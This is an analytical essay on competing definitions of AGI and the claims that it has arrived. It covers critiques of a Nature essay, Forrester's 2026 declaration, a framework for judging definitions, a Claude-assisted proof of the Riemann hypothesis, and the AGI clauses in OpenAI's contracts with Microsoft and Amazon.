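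The comparison with ENIAC supports the argument less than it seems to. ENIAC was general-purpose in a precise sense, because with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation that a later computer can. Nobody has shown that a chatbot with enough time could do whatever a better mind can. Alan Turing discovered computational universality, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Nature essay at Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have extended it to intelligence.

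Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also say that people resist their conclusion because they distrust the tests, are loyal to rival theories of AI, believe humans are special, or fear for jobs. Some critics may have such motives, but that isn't evidence that the chatbots were AGIs. A month later, Google DeepMind researchers rated the same generation of chatbots as only "Emerging AGI". The two groups hardly disagreed about what the chatbots could do, so their verdicts differ mainly because they set different thresholds for AGI.

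### Whether the definition has changed

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject Chen and colleagues' definition. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues can claim success only because they have redefined it as good performance on tests. (The abstract of the preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, makes the same charge.) They regard OpenAI's economic definition as another late redefinition.

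The history doesn't support Quattrociocchi and colleagues very well. Gubrud had already mentioned industrial work in 1997, and the researchers who revived the term used it mostly to name a research aim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure as a statement of the original idea. That measure rates an agent only by the rewards it earns, so it defines intelligence by behaviour, and they go on to reject such definitions.

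Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, has a better complaint about the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do. But they call it anthropocentric to object that a language model has no body, because people would consider a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it would fail their definition because it couldn't control a limb, as human minds do. Chen and colleagues also mention Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence, but the commenter Will Conner replies that Hawking had a human body and acted in the world through it.

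Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as DeepMind did in its levels of AGI. They would only have to say that they chose to leave out physical skill, and stop accusing people who include it of bias.

### What behaviour can show

The philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. In his comment he imagines a look-up table that contains a suitable reply to everything a person could type. It would pass any typed test but have no intelligence. The table is an old objection to Turing's test, and the usual answer is that nobody could build one. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant. He argues that if one unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour in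 principle, then behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, and a smaller unintelligent system might produce it too.

Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues only need behaviour to be good evidence of it, and the table does little to weaken that claim, since no system that has passed a test was such a table. Maudlin's other point is more damaging. When we infer intelligence from what other people say, we rely on knowing that they have brains like ours and didn't cheat. We also know that engineers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing to produce text like it. Someone who takes that into account may reasonably ask for more evidence from a model than from a person, without being biased against machines.

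Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a system that worked quite differently from a human could ever convince him by its performance alone, and he said no. On that view, no test of what a system can do could establish AGI, and people who study how systems work inside would have to settle the question. Most parties to the dispute would not accept this, including most of those who deny that AGI is here.

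Quattrociocchi and colleagues support the same objection with experiments. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then do it with new photographs. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons have a person's general reasoning. The critics have also compared how language models and people rate the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same rating, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

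That study is good evidence against the models tested, but it partly undermines the point it is used to support. Overconfidence on thin evidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by asking harder questions and recording the answers, without inspecting the models' internals. The result shows that the usual tests are too easy. Chen and colleagues could accept that and still hold that behaviour is what counts.

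### Reliability, learning and goals

The remaining critics accept that a machine should meet the human standard but deny that today's models do. Each names something that people have and models supposedly lack.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for reliability. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, that models make things up less often than they used to, and that people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. This would be a good answer to a demand for perfection, but reliability is a weaker demand. A clerk who makes an error in 1% of steps and catches nine errors out of ten would finish a 100-step job without a lasting error about 90% of the time. A system with the same error rate that catches none of its errors would do so only about 37% of the time. A commenter at Daily Nous makes a similar point, that a philosophy professor can say roughly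 where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are "completely unpredictable". That is an exaggeration, since OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice test, though less well after the last stage of training.

Another common demand is for sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is more intelligent. The slow learner may also need another ten years if the game changes. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the objection about learning within a task, since it mastered most of the games in fewer moves than people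 needed. The results don't address how much data was needed to train it.

Those who ask for continual learning want a system to keep what it learns. David Duffy, in the same comment thread, compares language models to patients with neurological deficits, such as memory loss from Korsakoff's syndrome, and doesn't think such a deficit makes a person less generally intelligent. The case of Henry Molaison supports him, though it also shows how much a person with such a deficit can't do. Later results have weakened this demand the least of the three. Even Forrester, the research and advisory firm that declared AGI in September 2026, says that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends.

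Some critics add that a general intelligence must have goals of its own. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked and could still have been intelligent. Conner thinks this reply needs much more argument, because he finds it plausible that general intelligence includes the ability to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. The Oracle example shows that some kind of intelligence can exist without initiative, but it doesn't settle whether general intelligence can, which is the point in dispute.

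Later results have weakened one reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the open mathematical problems that models had solved by early 2026. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these proofs came mostly from rapid search and recombining known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Neither explanation fits the later results. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May that a model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem of Paul Erdős. The company made its Navier–Stokes announcement in September, and several hundred further results followed in October. The critics' statement that models struggle with long chains of reasoning is therefore much weaker than when they wrote it, at least for mathematics.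 Their main claim, that success on some tasks doesn't establish general intelligence, is unaffected.

### Forrester's criteria of August 2025

Forrester reports that when Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". This criticism is fair to Huang, but it would not be fair to Chen and colleagues, who provide evidence and definitions and do not sell chips.

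*The Quiet Roar Of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Forrester report from August 2025, defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It predicted four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Competent AGI would work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over several days, and notice gaps in its own knowledge but not reliably fill them. Forrester expected this stage between 2026 and 2030.

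After Astra's release the firm announced that this stage had come. Its assessment covers the three abilities in the definition:

- **Tool-building.** Astra wrote its own Python libraries while it was playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, although nobody had told it to.
- **Learning.** It refined its actions as it played, but only within one session and with extra memory settings. Forrester says that this passes "just barely".
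- **Collaboration.** Forrester calls this the weak point. Models can clarify a goal in conversation, if unreliably, but they don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague over months.

Forrester published its criteria thirteen months earlier, so nobody can accuse it of writing them to fit Astra, but that doesn't make the claim sound. Its definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously and across domains, whereas its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only competence in one domain under close supervision. A system can therefore reach that stage without meeting the definition. Forrester also doesn't report whether Astra carried out related tasks over several days, which was part of the first stage.

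Forrester's assessment is also careless in places. It says frontier models before Astra scored only 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% in July. It also says competent AGI arrived a year earlier than anyone thought remotely possible, although Forrester's own forecast had included 2026.

Forrester also sells advice on what companies should do about AI. The announcement ends with an invitation to book a guidance session, and only clients can read the full report. Forrester gains when its readers believe that AGI is here, and it had the same interest when it wrote the criteria. Publishing the criteria early stopped it from changing them after the result, but not from making them easy to meet or judging the result generously. The early date adds little support to the claim unless someone without a stake does the scoring, from a text that everyone can read.

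### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework, DAF-AGI (June 2026), to expose such weaknesses. It is a procedure for judging definitions of AGI by how well they would let independent, competent people agree on whether a system qualifies. He rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria and doesn't add up the ratings, since a total would hide where a definition is weak. The table gives his ratings for the popular idea that AGI means doing better than humans on a broad set of cognitive tasks, and for the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

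| Criterion | Question | Better than humans at many tasks | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could competent judges agree on the outcome of a test? | partial | partial |
| Generality | Does it require breadth across areas that nobody can change after seeing the results? | low | partial |
| Autonomy | Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals? | low | partial |
| Comparison | Does it specify whom or what the system must match? | low | partial |
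| Stability | Does the same rule give comparable verdicts over time? | unstable | partial |

A definition can get a high rating for autonomy if it makes clear whether it requires autonomy. A judge evaluating a system that works only when prompted needs to know whether such a system can count as AGI.

The second part is an audit with five questions. Who wrote the definition? Who gains from a particular verdict? Who certifies that a system meets the definition? Can outsiders check the verdict or appeal against it? Who may revise the definition, and what must they disclose? Aguilera Briones keeps the answers separate from the ratings, because an interested author may still have written a good definition. Forrester wrote its own definition, gains from the verdict and certifies the result, and its announcement mentions no outside check. Aguilera Briones also warns governments that they would gain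 little by replacing a foreign company's definition with one from a domestic company they favour, because an interested party would still set the threshold.

He then tests the simplified claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they measure. The claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. It fails under DeepMind's levels, the human-ability profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's criterion of learning efficiency. The result is open under economic definitions, which require evidence that AI systems actually replace workers. He adds a sixth position, held by people who refuse to give a verdict because they consider the term AGI too empty to apply.

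The claim passes under only one of the five families of definitions, but that count doesn't settle the question. Aguilera Briones drew the boundaries between the families himself, and a claim about task performance was always likely to do best under definitions based on task performance. It is more informative that this family gets the worst ratings, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. That criticism applies only partly to Chen and colleagues, who require almost all human cognitive tasks, a standard that is harder to meet with a favourable selection than "many". They do share the family's weakness in comparing systems with humans, since they don't specify which human a system has to match.

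Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he selected the definitions, scored them and ran the test alone, and that nobody has yet checked whether others using his rules would reach the same ratings. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. Models have since scored close to the maximum on that kind of test, so the failure under Chollet's criterion needs reassessing, although ARC Prize still doesn't certify Astra.

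Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for public verdicts that trigger contracts or regulation. He accepts that a safety regulator might weigh them differently, preferring a definition that triggers warnings too early over one that judges can apply precisely.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a claim of superintelligence

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems for which the institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

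Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they describe four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge proved it.
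2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs checked the exported proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Anthropic researchers then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version and found no errors. It also reports that Alpöge had been joking when he said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, a figure that several news outlets had repeated as fact. By early December there was hardly any doubt that the proof was correct, but people did not yet fully understand it. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers ran to 265 pages and was unfinished. International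 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, drew a much larger conclusion from the proof, writing on X on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. He was replying to a joke about the proof, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name a model or offer specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued the same day that the proof shows machines becoming smarter than the best human experts.

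The proof is strong evidence of superhuman ability in one field, though less strong than it first appears. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler problem of the same kind, and found a way to replace the step that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out crucial parts of the rest, and Alpöge says that near the end it "far outpaced" him. The achievement therefore belongs to a model and an expert together. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, the problem was within human reach.

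It is also too early to say how original the proof is. Tao said in March that people prize problems like this one because a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. Understanding AI considers the proof still too long and too rough to tell whether it contains either. The same article says the ability may not carry over to other work, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

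Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that AI is "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" given what it still can't do in the physical world (post reproduced in NDTV, 2026). He said that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of driving data. He also said that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

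LeCun's examples, driving and housework, are a good answer to a claim of superintelligence because they are large areas of human life. They are a weaker answer to a claim of AGI, since Chen and colleagues would exclude them as physical skills. The cars and robots LeCun has in mind also don't run on the version of Claude that worked on the proof, so their failures are little evidence of what that model could learn.

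LeCun's example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours is about sample efficiency. One user objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is fair, since she already knows what a pedestrian is and how objects move. But Claude also starts out knowing a lot about pedestrians and traffic. A fair test would give a general model the same 20 hours in a car, and neither Musk nor LeCun cited such a test.

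## Economic criteria and the contract that depended on them

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter covers "most economically valuable work" and makes no exception for physical work, so it includes driving and a good deal of housework, which people pay for. Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI defined AGI in almost the same words, and for nearly seven years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI.

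### Which work, and how to count it

Imagine a small economy with four kinds of paid work, and an AI system that outperforms people at two of them.

| Work | Hours per week | Hourly wage | Wages per week | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and finance | 150 | $80 | $12,000 | yes |
| Office administration | 250 | $24 | $6,000 | yes |
| Care and cleaning | 400 | $15 | $6,000 | no |
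| Building and repair | 200 | $30 | $6,000 | no |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **$30,000** | |

The system is an AGI if work is measured by wages, because it outperforms people at 60% of the work ($18,000 of $30,000). It isn't an AGI if work is measured by hours (40%, or 400 of 1,000) or by occupations (exactly half), because neither share is "most" of the work. Wages are the most natural reading of "economically valuable", and they also favour language models, because many well-paid people work at a computer.

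Wages leave out unpaid work, however. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, in a policy paper on the labour market, proposed a "family benefit" that would treat care work as economically valuable. If households in the example also do 500 hours of unpaid care a week, valued at a paid carer's wage, the total rises by $7,500 and the system's share falls to 48%. OpenAI's proposal was about welfare, not AGI, but it would be odd to call care economically valuable there and then leave it out of the count for AGI.

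A system's success can also reverse the verdict. Suppose it becomes so cheap that spending on software, finance and administration falls by three quarters, from $18,000 to $4,500, while everything else stays the same. Those two kinds of work now make up only 27% of all spending. The system is as good as before, but it no longer outperforms people at most of the valuable work, because its low price has reduced the value of the two kinds it does better. Statisticians who measure inflation also have to deal with changing prices, and one of their solutions is to fix the weights in a base year, which the Charter does not do.

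"Outperform" is just as open to interpretation. A system might beat the median bookkeeper but lose to a good one, or do better work at a price nobody would pay. Astra, for instance, beat people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 but cost far more than the human testers. The reverse case matters more to workers, because a system that did slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price could replace most of them without outperforming anyone on quality.

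Economic criteria also differ in whether AI systems must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it. Aguilera Briones takes economic definitions to require evidence that AI systems are replacing workers. The Charter's wording fits ability better, since a system can outperform people in a trial before any employer uses it. Trials provide evidence sooner than employment figures do, but they cover only a sample of tasks. Employment figures cover the whole economy, but they arrive late and also reflect laws, habits and customers' preferences. For example, if a country required a human judge in every court, AI systems could not replace judges there even if they were able to do the work.

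### What the tests of paid work measure

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The tasks call for products such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. Other experts compare a model's product with a human professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

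That result does not show that the system outperforms humans at "most" work, because it includes ties and OpenAI had chosen occupations whose work is mainly digital. In the imaginary economy, a perfect score would cover only software, finance and administration, which make up 40% of hours. The tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so GDPval hardly tests whether a system can find out what a client wants and what is missing. That ability is much of the autonomy in the Charter's definition.

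Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work in place of the freelancer's. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

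In the same autumn, leading AI systems matched professionals on nearly half of one set of paid tasks and failed almost all of another. This is partly because the freelance projects were larger and needed many kinds of files, including video and 3D models. The scoring also differed. A flawed report can still tie with a human's flawed report, but an unusable building plan is worthless to a client. The 2.5% result predates all 2026 models, so it is not evidence about Astra.

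Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two newer tests of office work, but these scores don't measure what share of the economy's paid work it can do. To use such scores to judge a system under the Charter, someone would have to determine how much paid work each task represents and include the work that no benchmark covers.

### From "pre-AGI" technology to a vote of the board

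Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI*, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

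In the announcement, Brockman described an AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. That is far more than the Charter requires, and it is not based on paid work. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news post from the trial, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

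The contract uses the Charter's words, except that it has "a system" where the Charter has "systems". A collection of specialised programs that together did most paid work could perhaps have met the Charter's wording, but the contract required a single system. It is unknown whether the lawyers intended the difference.

The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the limit in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

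By 2023 OpenAI had published who would decide when it had "attained AGI". VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent would make that decision, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Three of the six, Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI.

Microsoft had no seat on this board but had some influence over who sat on it. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, including messages from November 2023, when the board had fired Altman and he was negotiating his return. Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about possible new directors. Nadella rejected one, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about another. Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, was therefore helping to choose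 the people who could make one. GeekWire's account contains no sign that anyone was thinking of the clause during these exchanges.

### The profit test

Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI's own statements or from court exhibits, but the best-known part of the story comes from a leak. In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion.

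The maximum existed because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019. In an email that July, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, called the cap "larger than 90% of public companies" and not "terribly constraining", according to GeekWire.

If profit were the whole test, an OpenAI program that could only design weight-loss drugs would count as AGI once it earned $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit target as an addition to the Charter's definition. In that case, the program would fail because it can't do most kinds of work. The phrase "only when" supports The Decoder's reading, since it makes the profits necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

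If OpenAI built a system that could do almost any job and gave it away, the system would meet the Charter's definition but earn nothing. OpenAI could argue that it still passed the profit test because it had the ability to earn $100 billion. Microsoft could reply that this ability depends on the competition. If three other companies offered equally good systems, none of them could charge much more than its costs. A fully general system might then never be able to make large profits, while a weaker system without rivals might. The test would therefore measure market power as well as the system's capabilities.

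This makes the profit test a poor criterion of general intelligence, but a sensible commercial term. Microsoft had agreed to lose its rights when OpenAI achieved AGI, and the test would have let it keep them at least until OpenAI had something that could earn enough to pay its early investors in full. A sum of money also looks easier to verify than intelligence, but the word "ability" removes much of that advantage, because the two companies would have had to agree on a forecast.

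That word may also explain an apparent conflict in the reporting. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. Yet by 2025, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. A declaration was years away if the test required actual profits, but OpenAI could have tried much sooner if it only had to be able to make them.

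### Who gained from an early declaration

The table shows what depended on the date of a declaration under each version of the terms. The first row is based on OpenAI's published statements and press reports, and the other rows are based on OpenAI's announcements.

| Terms in force | AGI declared early | AGI declared late or never |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI could keep the AGI out of Microsoft's licence | Microsoft kept its access, reportedly through 2030 |
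| October 2025 to April 2026, if a panel agreed | OpenAI could stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft lost its exclusive rights and its access to research methods | Microsoft kept its share of revenue and its exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 |
| From April 2026 | No published effect on payments or on the licence for models and products | The same |

Under the older terms, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, whatever either believed about the technology. Declaring it would still have been risky for OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's cloud and would have had to defend the claim in court, so the threat of a declaration was probably more useful to OpenAI than making one.

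Microsoft could also threaten OpenAI, because the 2019 deal gave it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI needed that approval to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called it "almost inevitable" that the theoretical debate would become a contractual dispute, but the companies negotiated instead.

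### A panel nobody met

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) published the new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. An "independent expert panel" would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's verdict would have far fewer consequences than a declaration had before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

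Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to stay below a limit on computing power until AGI was declared, so on this one point an early declaration would have suited Microsoft. Nolan (2025) judged in Fortune that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership, and OpenAI got its restructuring.

The announcement doesn't define AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, and TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* adds that they didn't say who would choose the members. The companies also didn't explain how the panel would vote, whether it could test unreleased models, how long it would have, whether either company could appeal, or whether the public would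 learn the result. Calling the panel "independent" means little without at least the members' names and the method of appointment. Nothing in the announcement supports TechRadar's claim that the deal made AGI "a formal, technical milestone".

The panel's role was also limited to verifying a declaration of AGI. It could protect Microsoft by stopping OpenAI from claiming AGI too early but, on the published terms, could not find that OpenAI had an AGI it hadn't declared. The arrangement therefore did not address public concern that a company might quietly build an AGI and deny it.

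The two chief executives had little respect for the concept they had put in the contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes both men. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had said in February that companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella's remark is at least consistent with wanting an outside panel.

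On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, the two companies said that nothing had changed between them. Their *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it remained the same, but it doesn't give the definition. The 2019 wording became public at the trial that spring, but it is unclear whether it was still in force by then, or whether the October agreement had kept the reported profit test.

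Two months later the clause had apparently been dropped, as OpenAI (2026) announced terms that mention neither AGI nor the panel. Under these terms, set out in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, dated 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence for models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

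Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, both concluded from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. This follows directly for the payments and is a good inference for the rest of the clause. Brockman supported that inference at the Astra briefing in September, when he said that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. Microsoft's rights to research methods remain uncertain, because they had depended on the panel and the April announcement doesn't cover them.

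OpenAI also no longer publicly describes a role for its board in determining when the company has attained AGI. The current version of *Our structure* describes the directors, safety committee and shareholders, but assigns nobody that task.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was an AGI

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it money in its first years, tried to get a court to decide the question. His *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco early that year, accused Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI companies of breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, among other things. In the text that HackerNoon published, he alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and then kept the technology closed for private gain. He also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, a decision that OpenAI's own rules reserved for its board.

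His evidence was thin. The complaint relied on the Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an early but incomplete AGI. An incomplete AGI is not yet an AGI, and being on the "threshold" of AGI may also mean not having reached it. The claim was weaker still under the Charter's definition, because GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs and needed a person to direct it at nearly every step.

Musk withdrew this lawsuit in June 2024 and brought another in federal court two months later. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This description omits autonomy, work and the word "most", and read literally would include a pocket calculator. The lawyers were summarising OpenAI's mission and probably didn't mean to define the term, but this is a third wording from a company whose largest contract depended on it.

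The trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, not whether it had built an AGI. According to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". She stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. Because the dismissal was based on timing, the judgment contains no finding on whether GPT-4 was an AGI and is not evidence either way.

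### Amazon's reported condition

OpenAI's contract with Amazon may also have included a condition about AGI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft. In February 2026, The Information reported that $35 billion of this would depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public. When OpenAI announced the investment on 27 February, it said Amazon would start with $15 billion and invest the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI didn't name the conditions, so the announcement doesn't confirm that reaching AGI was one of them.

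If the report is right, the incentives were simpler than in the Microsoft deal. OpenAI would have gained $35 billion in investment by declaring AGI early, and Amazon would have wanted a say in who certified it. No certifier or definition appears in the reports, perhaps because the deal had an alternative condition. Amazon would also owe the money once OpenAI listed its shares, which anyone can check, and neither company would then have to decide what an AGI is.

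## Internal criteria and how they differ from public ones

An AI company can avoid defining AGI, but it still has to decide when a model needs tighter security and who may use it. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is little help with these decisions, because a model could become dangerous long before it outperformed people at most paid work. Companies therefore also use internal criteria, which they apply to their own systems to plan or make decisions. Some of these are secret, like the profit test in the Microsoft contract, but several of the most important appear in published safety documents.

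A company has good reasons to word its internal and public criteria differently. It writes a mission for recruits, investors and the public, and the wording has to last for years, so a vague phrase does little harm. An employee deciding this week whether to release a model needs a condition she can check with the evidence at hand. Publishing an exact condition is also a risk for the company, because outsiders can then hold the company to it.

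The table compares the Charter's definition with three criteria that OpenAI and Anthropic have used to track their own systems. The last two concern research and development (R&D) on AI itself.

| Criterion | Condition | Evidence | Certifier | Consequence of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not specified | Formerly OpenAI's board | Formerly a limit on Microsoft's licence |
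| OpenAI's five levels | A short phrase for each level | A demonstration to staff | OpenAI's managers | None reported |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Carries out well-defined research tasks, some of them several days long | Usage records and success rates | OpenAI | None announced |
| Anthropic's AI R&D threshold | Replaces researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Tests, staff surveys, trends in scores | Anthropic | A more comprehensive risk report |

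### OpenAI's five levels

At a meeting in July 2024, OpenAI's managers described a scale of progress to employees. The Decoder lists its five levels:

1. Chatbots, which use ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can make new inventions.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

The managers said that OpenAI was about to reach Level 2, with systems that could solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.

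OpenAI's scale, as made public, is less specific than those for self-driving vehicles, to which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) likens it. The standard vehicle scale specifies what the human driver still has to do at each level, such as whether she must keep watching the road, so an engineer can test a car against it. No comparable criteria for OpenAI's levels became public, so outsiders could not tell how many inventions a system needs to count as an Innovator.

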